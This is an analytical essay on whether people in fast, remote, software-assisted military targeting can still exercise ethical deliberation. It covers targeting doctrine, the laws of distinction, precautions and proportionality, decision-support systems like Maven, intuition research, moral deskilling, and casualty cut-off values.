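# Ethical Deliberation in Fast, Remote, Data-Driven Military Targeting

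## How a targeting cycle works and what the law asks of it

Targeting means choosing what an armed force will attack, matching a weapon or other means to it, and judging the result. Most of it is staff work. Intelligence analysts, planners, lawyers and weapons specialists prepare each target, a commander approves it, and an aircrew or gun battery carries out the strike. Some drone crews do so from another continent. Several armed forces now use software that merges satellite images, drone video, intercepted communications and other data, and proposes targets faster than analysts could alone. This combination of speed, distance and data raises the question of whether the people who propose, check and approve a strike can still weigh whether it is right and act on their answer. That depends largely on the details of the procedure and the law that governs it.

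### The six phases

American and NATO staffs follow nearly the same procedure, the joint targeting cycle ("joint" because the army, navy and air force share it). Both the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divide it into six phases, and a staff may work on several at once.

In phase 1 the commander sets objectives and issues guidance on which kinds of target come first, what criteria an identification must meet, what the force may do to each kind of target, and which subordinates may validate targets on the commander's behalf. Also in this phase, the North Atlantic Council, which represents NATO's member governments, approves the broad sets of targets from which the alliance's commanders may choose.

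In phase 2, target development, analysts study the enemy as a collection of systems. An air defence network, for instance, consists of radars, missile sites, airfields, fuel stores and communications, and how much a single radar matters depends on what the rest of the network cannot do without it. For each candidate target, the analysts compile a folder on what it is, where it is, what it does and why it matters. Operations staff then validate the target by checking that attacking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and how troops may use force.

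In phase 3, capabilities analysis, specialists work out how many weapons of which type would produce the desired effect, given the target's size and hardness and the angle at which the weapon arrives. They also estimate unwanted effects, including civilian casualties. In phase 4, the staff give the commander a prioritized draft list of targets to approve, reject or change. Planners assign aircraft, munitions and sensors, and orders go out to the units.

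In phase 5, the units plan and carry out the strikes. Because the situation keeps changing, they have to check again that a planned target still contributes to the objective and that its recorded location is still accurate. Phase 6 is an assessment of how much damage the strike did, how the weapon performed, what harm came to civilians, and whether to attack again. The findings are used in the next cycle.

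### No-strike lists and collateral damage estimates

This staff work produces two lists that directly affect civilians. A no-strike list records objects, such as hospitals and places of worship, that a force must not attack because international law or policy protects them. A restricted target list records valid military targets with conditions attached, such as limits on when or how a unit may strike them.

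A clinic that nobody has entered on a no-strike list is still protected by law, but a planner who checks the list will find no warning about it. The allies also disagree about when a listed site loses its protection. Under NATO's text, a hospital that houses an enemy command post but still treats patients remains protected. The United States entered a formal reservation, arguing that an object either is a military objective or is not, and that NATO's wording would let an army shield a headquarters by placing it inside a working hospital.

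A collateral damage estimate is a forecast of the unintended casualties and damage that an attack may cause. NATO has no method of its own and uses the American one. Certified analysts start with the target's location and its distance from civilian buildings, then vary the weapon, the method of attack and the time of day to see whether the expected harm falls. The commander receives the result alongside the weapons analysis. If the expected harm exceeds criteria set for the theatre of war, the decision passes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that commanders must not rely on the estimate alone when deciding whether to strike or to refer the decision upward.

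Such an estimate is based on the analysts' description of the target. If they have mistaken what a building is or who lives next door, the estimate will contain the same mistake.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

In deliberate targeting, a staff plans strikes in advance against targets it already knows. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear or change too late for that process, usually within the current 24 hours of operations. The two differ in timing rather than in the kind of target, so the same bridge could fall under either. An "on-call" target involves both, because a staff plans the strike in advance without setting a time, and a unit usually carries it out through dynamic targeting.

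The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standard of diligence in deliberate and dynamic targeting, but acknowledge that staff may know less about a dynamic target at the time of the strike. A dynamic target counts as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. A commander can also designate certain targets as time-sensitive and accept a higher risk in attacking them, after weighing the risk to civilians and friendly forces against the danger of letting the target go. The doctrine's examples are a ship carrying weapons of mass destruction towards the force and a long-sought enemy leader who has just been located. NATO's targeting procedure does not cover troops returning fire in close combat.

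Within phase 5, dynamic targeting follows a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In an imagined case, a surveillance drone over a contested town films two trucks outside a brick workshop at ten at night and men carrying long crates into it. The workshop is not on any list. A bakery adjoins it, and a family lives across the lane.

*Find.* The analysts have detected something that deserves a closer look, which the doctrine calls an emerging target. They can discard it, enter it on the no-strike list, pass it to the planners who handle deliberate targeting, keep watching, or treat it as a potential target that needs quick action. They choose the last option because the crates may be gone by morning.

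*Fix.* Operators turn more sensors on the workshop to establish what it is and exactly where it is. The goal, which NATO calls positive identification, is to be reasonably certain of the object's function and location, and that it is a valid military objective. An intercepted radio call from the yard mentions rockets. The analysts also estimate how long the opportunity to strike will last.

*Track.* Somebody keeps watching because the trucks and the people will move, even though the workshop will not. If the team loses sight of a moving target, it usually has to return to the previous step.

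*Target.* Most of the checking happens in this step. Staff check the workshop against the commander's guidance, the law, the rules of engagement and the lists. They select a weapon, estimate the harm to the bakery and the house, clear the airspace and present options to the approver, the person who must consent to the strike. According to the doctrine, this can take a long time, and staff may start parts of it during the earlier steps. The approver consents to one small bomb at two in the morning, when the bakery is empty.

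In the *engage* phase, the order goes to an aircrew, who have to receive and understand it. Identification continues until the crew releases the weapon, and a light in the bakery window would be a reason to stop and ask.

In the *assess* phase, the crew check whether the weapon hit and make a first estimate of the damage. That estimate does not normally justify a second attack, but a confirmed miss may.

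The steps can also merge. If one aircraft carries both the camera and the bomb, find and fix may happen almost together, with far less coordination and a much shorter approval. If the analysts had instead passed the workshop to the deliberate planners, it would have received a target folder and joined the queue for formal validation, and there might have been days to watch who came and went.

### Decision-support systems and the Maven Smart System

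Software can assist at each of these steps without firing anything. A decision-support system gathers and ranks information and recommends actions, while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) argues that the long international debate about autonomous weapons has drawn attention away from other military uses of AI that may matter more.

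*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision support to the 1970s. The older programs follow written rules and always return the same output for the same input; one might compute an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Machine-learning systems derive their rules from examples. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war, explains this difference in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned. A machine-learning system identifies a missile by how closely an object matches the things labelled "missile" in its training data. The result is a probability, and the user may find it hard to learn what that probability is based on.

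Systems also differ in whether they only describe what they detect or also recommend a response. One may report that a vehicle is an armoured fighting vehicle. Another may report, with 85% confidence, that the vehicle is an enemy tank and a threat, and recommend long-range artillery. This matters to the operator, who must still work out what to do about the vehicle if given only a description. Wood and colleagues treat intelligence processing and target nomination separately because an objection to one kind of system may not apply to another. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that the word "support" assumes the software strengthens human judgement, when it may also weaken it.

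The Maven Smart System is the US military's main targeting and command software. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring commercial AI into military work. Google was an early partner but left after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a protest letter. Palantir, a data-analysis company, then built the interface, while Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others supplied the AI models. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, described the result in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) as a kind of Google Earth for war. The user sees a map with white dots that carry information such as coordinates, elevation, what is at the spot and whether it is friendly or hostile. The system has more than 25,000 accounts in use across every US combatant command.

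Manson is less specific about what the system takes in. The early models worked on imagery in which an object might cover as few as three pixels. Wood and colleagues give a fuller list for another Palantir product, MetaConstellation, which draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media posts. They take that list from Palantir's material and warn that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without scrutiny.

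According to Manson, Maven helps its users search through data, identify and select targets, and match each target with a suitable weapon. These functions fall under target development (phase 2) and capabilities analysis (phase 3) of the cycle. For targets that emerge during operations, the same functions support the steps from "find" to "target" within phase 5, where a headquarters also uses Maven as a shared picture to follow events. Manson does not describe the software approving a strike or releasing a weapon, so it counts as decision support.

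The Pentagon had wanted the models to tell men, women and children apart. In one early case Microsoft found this too difficult and used only two categories, people and vehicles, although experienced human screeners could distinguish a weapon on somebody's shoulder from a basket of groceries. Manson stresses that the early failures do not represent the current models, which improved markedly during American support for Ukraine after 2022. Her account is one reporter's description of a system whose workings are partly secret, and it does not establish how often the current models are wrong.

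### Distinction, precautions and proportionality

The law of armed conflict applies to a strike regardless of what software the staff used. Its main rules on attacks appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, but it accepts the core of these rules as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

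Distinction means that a force may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. A workshop full of rockets qualifies, but it probably stops qualifying once the rockets are gone and carpenters are using it again.

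When a commander is in doubt about an object normally devoted to civilian purposes, NATO presumes that it is not contributing to military action. The United States rejected this rule in 2021, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that it might require more certainty than combat allows. A 2023 revision of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual moved closer to NATO's wording.

Article 57 of the Protocol, on precautions, requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimize it. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must give civilians an effective warning unless circumstances do not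 permit one.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, and they have no common unit of measurement. The law sets no ratio of civilian deaths to destroyed rockets. A collateral damage estimate can inform the commander's assessment of the harm, but NATO describes it as an aid to the commander's judgement, not a replacement for it. Even when the estimate falls within an approved level, the commander must still decide whether the harm would be excessive.

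Precautions and proportionality are separate duties, and an attack can satisfy one and breach the other. Suppose that bombing the workshop at six in the morning would kill two bakers, and that a court would not call their deaths excessive for destroying a large store of rockets. If the force could have struck at two, when the bakery was empty, without losing any military advantage, attacking at six would still breach the duty to take feasible precautions.

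Lawyers judge these decisions by the standard of the reasonable commander, asking what a competent commander acting in good faith would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. A strike may therefore be lawful even if it causes civilian deaths that nobody could have expected. But ignorance is not always an excuse. In NATO's formulation, those who carry out an attack rely on the facts available to them and also on those "that they should reasonably have obtained". The ICRC applies similar reasoning to software. Commanders may use a system's output, and it may help them meet their duty to assess information from all available sources. But a legal judgement that rests on the output of a single system is unlikely to meet that duty, and people must make the judgement themselves.

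### Feasibility and haste

The duty depends heavily on the meaning of "feasible". NATO defines it as what is practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, using all the information reasonably available. The time available is one of those circumstances. A crew that has found a missile launcher about to fire can do little more than confirm what it is seeing. The same duty demands much more of a staff considering a warehouse that has stood for thirty years, because they can study old photographs, watch the street for a few days and ask somebody who knows the town.

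Sometimes, though, the enemy is not about to move or fire, and the attacker has created the shortage of time. The headquarters may have set itself a quota, put too few people on verification, or bought software that proposes targets faster than its staff can check them. If a check was possible and the staff skipped it only to keep up the pace, it is hard to argue that the check was not feasible. An order to hurry does not change this, because NATO doctrine allows targeting guidance to be stricter than the law but never more permissive. The ICRC concludes that a faster tempo may bring a military benefit but adds to the risk for civilians when it prevents a thorough look at the available information.

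Commanders can reply that circumstances include military ones, and that the pace of a whole campaign can be an advantage in itself, since an enemy under attack everywhere at once has less chance to disperse, hide or shoot back. They can add that a day spent watching one building slows the campaign elsewhere, even if that building could be struck later. The law allows this argument, because it sets no minimum time for a decision and does not forbid speed. But commanders still need a reason why delay would have been a military disadvantage in the particular case. The workshop provides one, because the crates may leave before dawn, but a commander would have to explain why the warehouse on the corner could not wait until the following week.

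## What counts as ethical deliberation

The law forbids some strikes and permits many others, but it rarely requires a commander to carry out a lawful strike. Even when the staff lawyer has no objection, someone still has to decide whether to go ahead. Ethical deliberation means that someone with the power to act on the result weighs the reasons for and against a strike, including reasons to leave a lawful target alone.

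Ethical deliberation requires that the person deciding know the morally relevant facts, such as who is in the building and what they are doing there. They must also have real alternatives, including waiting and not striking, as well as time to weigh them and the power to refuse. An approver who knows about a brick workshop, a bakery and a family across the lane is still not deliberating if a superior will order the strike regardless. Another approver may have full authority and the whole night to think, but if they have read only that the site is a rocket store with low expected civilian harm, they cannot weigh anything that summary leaves out.

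*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), a study of how language models choose targets in simulated conflicts, proposes a similar term, "meaningful human deliberation". It refers to an operator's capacity to assess and compare courses of action that an AI system has generated, with enough time and an awareness of the system's limits. Drinkall treats this as a precondition for meaningful human control, the contested phrase that diplomats and lawyers use for the authority people should keep over weapons. The definition covers time well, but it includes only the alternatives that the system generates. If the system offers three ways to bomb the workshop, an operator can compare them carefully without considering whether to bomb it at all.

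Drinkall also leaves the power to refuse out of the definition, and treats a means of halting an attack as a condition better suited to autonomous weapons. But people who work with less autonomous systems can lack that power in practice even when they formally have it. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, retell a case from Peter Singer's *Wired for War*. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft that the system had mistaken for Iraqi rockets. The soldiers could have vetoed the launches but were unwilling to overrule what they saw as the computer's better judgement.

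### Legal checks, rules and reflexes

A legal check establishes whether a strike is permissible. It can require considerable judgement, since proportionality is more than arithmetic, but it leaves out some of what a decent person might consider. Proportionality counts harm to civilians, so if the men carrying crates into the workshop are fighters, their deaths do not enter the calculation. Suppose the drone's camera shows that most of them are frightened conscripts barely out of school, and that they will leave within the hour while the crates stay. An approver might prefer to wait and destroy the rockets without killing them. The law would not require the delay, but the approver would still have a reason to wait, and would have to weigh it against the chance that the crates leave too.

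Someone who follows a rule only has to see whether the case falls under it. Any deliberation took place when the rule was written. This often helps, since an entry on a no-strike list protects a clinic even when targeting staff are too tired to think clearly. But rules have exceptions, and Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that recognising an exception takes more than another rule. They still want rules as a check on snap judgements, because a commander whose intuition departs sharply from the rule has reason to reconsider.

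Someone acting on a trained reflex does not even ask whether the rule fits. A gunner who has drilled for years rightly fires at an incoming missile as soon as the warning sounds, but does so without weighing whether to hold fire. A person can also notice a reason in an instant, as soldiers have described doing, so speed alone does not make the gunner's response a reflex.

### The naked soldier

The political philosopher Michael Walzer collected several such descriptions from war memoirs and letters. Robert Graves was sniping in the First World War when he saw a German through his telescopic sight, taking a bath about seven hundred yards away. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the bather. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, held his fire when a half-dressed man ran along a parapet holding up his trousers. Orwell had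 come to shoot Fascists, but he saw this man as a fellow creature. Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant, crept up to the Austrian trenches at night and in the morning had a young officer in his sights. When the officer lit a cigarette, Lussu wanted one too.

All of these men were lawful targets, and a legal check would have been short. Each was an enemy soldier, none had surrendered or was lying wounded, and no civilians were at risk. The men with the rifles hesitated because of the bath, the trousers and the cigarette, which are irrelevant to a legal check.

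Lussu's case satisfies all four requirements. He could see the man and what he was doing. He could shoot or hold his fire, and good cover gave him time to consider it. He believed that the war was necessary and that his duty was to fire, but he also thought that leading a hundred men against another hundred was different from picking out one man and killing him. He asked whether his corporal would shoot, and the corporal said no. It is less clear whether Orwell's case satisfies the requirements. He had a few seconds, reported a feeling rather than an argument, and admitted that he was a poor shot who would probably have missed.

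Sparing a soldier can also put others at risk. At Anzio in the Second World War, Raleigh Trevelyan told one of his men to scare off a German soldier who was wandering in the sunrise. A sergeant objected that the German would tell his friends where the British trenches were. The sergeant had a point. Someone who weighed that risk and then fired would have deliberated just as much as Trevelyan did.

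Philosophers disagree about what these stories prove. For Walzer, soldiers as a class have become dangerous to others and may be killed even in the bath, so sparing one is a kindness that goes beyond duty. *Killing Naked Soldiers* (2005) argues that the bather shows there is no clear, morally relevant line between those who fight and those who do not, and that armies should keep the distinction but accept much tighter limits on their tactics. Deliberation is possible without settling this dispute, as long as the bath gives somebody a reason that could count in favor of sparing the soldier.

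Wood and Rebera use the case in this modest way. They argue that a targeting system may correctly identify a combatant and still miss whatever raises doubt about attacking him. They add that people respond to such things in ways that nobody can write down as rules, and that developers would probably have programmed the ability if rules could capture it. But the machine-learning systems they discuss also pick up patterns that nobody wrote down, so the lack of rules doesn't show that machines can't have the ability. A developer could train a detector to flag men who are washing, though somebody would have to think of bathing beforehand, and a correct label would not settle how much the bathing should matter.

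### Slow reasoning and quick perception

Whether Orwell deliberated depends on whether good judgement must be slow and explicit. Drinkall thinks it must be, at least in strategy, and relies on a distinction that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous. "System 1" thinking is automatic and almost effortless, like hearing tiredness in a friend's voice, while "System 2" thinking is deliberate and takes attention, like filling in a tax form. On this view, only System 2 thinking lets people question their assumptions.

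A well-known puzzle supports the slow view. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but a quick check shows it costs five. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), report error rates of about 50% at top American universities and up to 90% at less selective ones. Explicit reasoning also helps in a headquarters because colleagues can challenge reasons that are put into words.

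Even slow reasoning depends on what comes to mind automatically. People who are first asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 later estimate a much higher price than people asked about $30,000. The high figure makes them think of Mercedes and the low one of Volkswagens, but they confidently deny that the figure influenced them. A staff officer who spends an hour on a casualty estimate could depend just as much on the first number that appeared on the screen.

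On the other view, a well-trained person can judge rightly in seconds. This view goes back to Aristotle, who called the relevant virtue phronesis, usually translated as practical wisdom. It is the ability to see what a particular situation requires and choose accordingly. Aristotle distinguished it from technical skill, which produces things by fixed methods, and from knowledge of universal truths. Wood and Rebera favour a version in which the virtuous person usually sees what to do without consulting a rule, and needs explicit procedures only when the case is unclear even to someone experienced.

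Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies experts at work, found something similar among the commanders of firefighting companies. Under pressure, they usually thought of only one option, though he and his colleagues had expected them to compare two. The commanders had more than a decade of experience, so they recognised the kind of fire in front of them and a plausible plan came to mind. They then imagined carrying out the plan to see whether it would work. If it had a flaw they changed it, and if they could not easily fix it they moved on to the next most plausible plan. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making, and other researchers have found it in fields including military command and the management of offshore oil platforms.

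Targeting decisions still need real alternatives, even though good commanders rarely compare any. A fire commander has no doubt that the fire should go out, and can run through a plan mentally to see whether it will work. In targeting, the harder question is often whether to act at all, and running through a plan doesn't answer it. A team whose job is to prepare strikes will probably think of a strike first. The approver need not compare several options, but somebody has to raise the possibility of waiting or leaving the target alone, because people relying on recognition may never think of it.

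Aristotle can also be read as supporting slower deliberation, not only the fast view. Ringquist and Thompson, who both teach at the US Army's staff college, also start from phronesis in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026), but they locate it in deliberation and worry that software will cut the deliberation short. They compare the temptation to accept a quick, technically correct recommendation to Aristotle's akrasia, or weakness of will. The comparison fits an officer who knows she should check and does not bother, but it fits less well if she sincerely believes the machine is right, since weakness of will normally means acting against one's own better judgement.

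Wood and Rebera allow for the limits of quick judgement by treating judgement as a finite resource that fatigue and overload use up. They argue that a commander should by default avoid opaque systems, whose workings users cannot follow. She should hand work to one only if she expects otherwise to run out of judgement before the important decisions are over, and only after trying simpler software and human subordinates. They imagine a meter that shows her remaining judgement on a scale from 100 to 0. If she has delegated anything, the meter should read close to 0 at the end of the day; otherwise, she delegated more than she needed to. This advice is hard to apply because nobody has such a meter and a tired person is a poor judge of her own tiredness. It would also leave her with almost no judgement for a target that turns up late. As a safeguard, Wood and Rebera say that superiors should take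 such decisions away from people who are unfit to make them.

### When intuition can be trusted

Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein admired the experts he watched. Writing together, they agreed that intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the person has had the chance to learn them through practice and feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the feedback must be immediate and accurate.

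Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Interviewers later helped them identify the signs they were using, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. Each nurse also learned from the blood test whether she had been right.

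Kahneman had a very different experience as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. After watching and interviewing them, he felt sure he knew who would do well. Results from the training school showed his assessments were almost worthless, yet he still felt certain. Confidence is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. It tends to rise when the available information is coherent, even if it is flimsy.

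People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. An early twentieth-century physician was good at predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them himself.

Kahneman and Klein wrote about professions in general, so applying their conditions to remote targeting takes some inference. They class warfare, like poker, as an uncertain setting in which skill still improves the odds. They also observe that professionals are usually expert in some parts of their job and not in others. A 1992 review by James Shanteau, which they draw on, lists photo interpreters among the occupations where researchers have found real expertise, and intelligence analysts among those where they have found poor performance. A targeting team does both kinds of work. Recognising a rocket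 launcher from above is a fairly regular task, and trainers can show an analyst thousands of images and say immediately which answers were right. Working out who the men in a yard are and what they intend is much harder, especially when the enemy has reason to hide it.

Feedback is just as uneven. The crew learn within minutes whether the bomb hit the workshop, but they may never learn who was inside, because a collapsed roof looks much the same whoever is under it and nobody from their side may ever visit. If the staff then assume that any man killed at a rocket store was a fighter, each strike will seem to confirm the judgement behind it, as the physician's dirty hands confirmed his judgement. The crew learn even less when they hold fire, because the man they spared drives away and they do not find out whether he was a farmer.

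Even with better reporting, no test could settle whether it was right to kill the bather, in the way that a blood test settles whether the infant was ill. People can still improve at such moral judgements by explaining them and hearing objections, as Lussu did to a small extent when he turned to his corporal. But approving five hundred strikes does not give an officer the kind of skill that a nurse gains from caring for five hundred infants. Trained recognition can justify identifying a launcher quickly, and perhaps noticing quickly that something about a scene is wrong, but it is a much weaker justification for deciding quickly that a strike is worth the lives it will take.

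### Moral deskilling

People need practice to keep whatever skill they have at moral judgement. Moral deskilling, a phrase French and Lindsay credit to the philosopher Shannon Vallor, is the loss of that skill through lack of use. Their argument follows Aristotle, who held that people become brave or just by doing brave or just things. Many armed forces teach ethics this way, as habits of character. An officer who mostly watches a system produce answers gets little practice in weighing reasons and becomes less likely to notice when an answer is wrong.

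French and Lindsay compare this to navigation. The US Naval Academy dropped its requirement for celestial navigation once ships had GPS, then brought it back after the fleet reported that officers needed it. Celestial navigation served as a backup if an enemy jammed the satellites and helped sailors notice when the electronic position was wrong. The analogy is limited because the stars give a navigator a correct answer to check against, and moral judgement has no equivalent.

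Ringquist and Thompson think that deskilling can set in even when the software improves decisions, because the habit of deferring is what matters for character. A headquarters could therefore get better results while its staff become worse at judging. They also accept that a commander who ignores a useful tool lacks prudence, and their remedy is to train staffs both with and without AI. The argument is plausible, but it rests on how habits form in general. None of these writers measures officers' moral judgement before and after they start using such software, so the size of the effect is unknown.

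Wood and Rebera reply that their rule would limit the loss, because a commander who uses opaque systems only as a last resort keeps practising. They concede they have no sure remedy if one system always takes over the same task. Their reply also assumes that commanders use these systems sparingly, but staffs use software like Maven as part of their ordinary work.

### The four requirements as a yardstick

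To have the facts in view, the person deciding needs an accurate label and must also be able to notice things that nobody thought to list, such as a bath. One well-developed plan may be enough if waiting and not striking are also options and somebody has seriously considered them.

Some judgements take longer than others. An analyst with years of practice and feedback may need only seconds to recognise a launcher. Deciding whether destroying it is worth a family's lives takes longer, because the person deciding has had no such practice and must rely on reasons that a colleague can question. Experiments are needed to establish how much haste damages that kind of reasoning.

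People must be able in practice to refuse without first proving the machine wrong, and a refusal must stop the strike unless someone with authority considers the reasons for it and overrules it. Graves was free not to shoot the bather, but that did not save the man, because Graves handed the rifle to a sergeant who shot him.

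## Where in the cycle moral judgement is exercised

Graves could decide about the bather on the spot, because most of what mattered was visible through his telescopic sight. A targeting staff makes such a decision in stages. By the time an approver sees a target, other people have settled what the campaign is for, what the force may attack, how sure the analysts must be, and how many expected civilian deaths require a decision from a higher headquarters. These choices are partly moral, because they affect who dies. The table lists them for an American operation, with rough times that vary by campaign.

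| Choice | Who decides | How long before the strike | What they can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The President, the Defense Secretary and senior commanders | Weeks or months | The purpose of the war, but nothing about particular buildings |
| Rules of engagement | The same people, with their lawyers | Weeks or months, with changes as the war goes on | Kinds of target and likely situations |
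| Evidence needed to call something a military target | The headquarters running the campaign | Usually before the campaign | How reliable its sources have been in general |
| Casualty threshold | The President, the Defense Secretary or a senior commander | Usually before the campaign | The rough value of each kind of target |
| Software settings | Developers and headquarters staff | Years for the design, hours for a filter | Test results, perhaps from a different place |
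| Approval of one target | A commander or a delegated approver | Days for a planned strike, minutes for a dynamic one | What the staff present |
| Weapon release | An aircrew or gun battery | Seconds | The latest view of the place, but little of its background |

### Choices made before there is a target

At a briefing in March 2026, on the tenth day of the war against Iran, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth listed three objectives: to destroy Iran's missiles and the industry that makes them, to destroy its navy, and to deny it nuclear weapons permanently (Department of War transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). The first objective makes factories, which employ civilians, candidates for attack. Nobody choosing it could know who would be on shift on a given night, but without it analysts would have had less reason to look at the factories.

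Rules of engagement narrow the objectives to who and what a force may attack. That same month, an American submarine torpedoed the Iranian frigate *Dena* on its way home from a naval event in India. According to the WBUR radio discussion *Is the U.S. fighting a war without rules?* (2026), 87 people aboard died and 61 were still missing. Mark Nevitt, a former Navy lawyer, thought the attack was probably planned in advance, in which case the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the Defense Secretary would have made the decision. An enemy warship is ordinarily a lawful target even when sailing home, so the choice to sink it resembles the choice about the bather. If Nevitt is right, most of that choice had been made before it reached the submarine's crew.

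Combatant commands, the large headquarters that run American operations, set the standard of evidence under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which made them responsible for the requirements for positive identification. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* describes another American manual, from 2016, with 230 pages of rules and definitions for picking valid targets. Such standards trade one kind of mistake against another. If a command requires two independent sources rather than one before a house counts as an enemy headquarters, its forces will bomb fewer homes by mistake but miss some headquarters.

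The allies have also differed over how late in the cycle identification must come. Italy entered a reservation to *AJP-3.9* (2016), an earlier edition of NATO's targeting doctrine, holding that only dynamic targeting always requires identification in the execution phase. Under this reading, identification for a planned strike could come earlier, and the evidence could be older when the bomb falls.

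Software adds moral choices that may not look like moral choices. King (2024) argues in *Digital Targeting* that armed forces have used AI mainly to process data for intelligence and targeting, and much less to automate weapons. If so, many of the important settings control what the software shows and filters out. Suppose a headquarters tells its system to display only vehicles that match a missile launcher with at least 90% confidence, then lowers the figure to 70% because too few targets are coming through. The staff will see more launchers, but also more water tankers mistaken for launchers. Whoever lowers the figure may consider it a technical adjustment, and an approver who is shown a tanker as a target may not know about the change.

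People who have months to consider targets know them only as categories, such as factories, frigates or men carrying weapons. A pilot who can see a light in a bakery window has seconds to decide, and may know little about why the workshop being targeted matters. Whoever designs a targeting procedure has to decide which of them should make most of the moral judgements.

### The argument for deciding in advance

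One approach is to assign most of the moral judgement to people who have months to collect facts, hear objections and reconsider. They can then write their conclusions into rules, lists and thresholds. When a target appears, a crew that follows those rules acts within minutes on a judgement that took weeks to reach.

Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* defends this view for autonomous systems. A commander who authorises a system to attack certain kinds of target within set limits delegates the execution but keeps the responsibility, because the judgement was made during planning and when the limits were set. Filler sees the ethical risk in commanders defining those limits vaguely or carelessly, rather than in the machine's speed. He adds that the telegraph, the radio and the intercontinental missile had already forced commanders to delegate authority before they knew the details.

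American doctrine from the Joint Chiefs of Staff similarly requires staffs to fully anticipate and plan for time-sensitive targets, its most urgent kind. Staffs can do this because they normally know what such a target is, for instance a mobile missile, and lack only its location.

They also give an example from the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan in 2003. Before the strike, American teams used radio broadcasts and posters to tell friendly civilians to avoid the area. On the night of 16 September, intelligence staff detected the target outside a remote village. Others assessed the likely collateral damage, and the crew of an AC-130 gunship attacked, killing eight fighters by the army's count. The decision to fire came quickly, but the villagers were protected partly by work that others had done beforehand. The story first appeared in an army artillery magazine, so it is the army's own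 account.

Advance decisions can also include reasons that go beyond the law. The North Atlantic Council may put a place on NATO's no-strike list for policy reasons alone, and Germany entered a reservation to the NATO text clarifying that attacking such a place would not always be illegal. In those cases somebody has already weighed a reason to spare a lawful target, and a pilot who obeys the list need not reconsider it. People working calmly at a distance may also judge better than a crew that has just lost a friend.

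### One number for many strikes

The American military's non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV) was a clear attempt to fix a moral judgement in advance. It was the number of expected civilian deaths, as estimated by analysts, above which a commander needed permission from a higher level to strike. Under the 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a strike above the NCV received the label "CDE 5-High" and automatically counted as sensitive, which sent it into a special review.

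Bombing the brick workshop while two bakers were next door would have needed a higher commander's consent with a cut-off of zero, but the local commander could have approved it with a cut-off of five. Either way, somebody still had to judge proportionality separately.

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, told the trade publication Defense Daily how the numbers began. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, the crew of a Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar walking to his car in Kandahar with four people around him. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards, but a lawyer at Central Command in Florida said nobody could prove it and refused the shot. Omar drove off and the Americans lost him.

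Some months later Central Command held a conference to set limits in advance. If the limit was six and there were four people around the target, the general could go ahead. According to Gersten, the purpose was largely to stop lawyers and other second-guessers from interfering. The limit was 30 during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. For much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, but 30 for Osama bin Laden.

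A cut-off of six civilian deaths would have ended the argument in Kandahar without settling who the four people were. That is defensible, because if killing Omar justified six civilian deaths, the answer would have been the same whether or not the four were bodyguards. But someone must have made that judgement with a target like Omar in mind, and not just picked a number to avoid objections from lawyers.

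Which strikes a cut-off permits also depends on whom analysts count. Adams (2017), an American major, argues that they should not count wounded fighters, because the law protects the wounded from deliberate attack but not from incidental harm. Under his rule, a strike expected to kill three wounded fighters and nobody else would pass a cut-off of zero.

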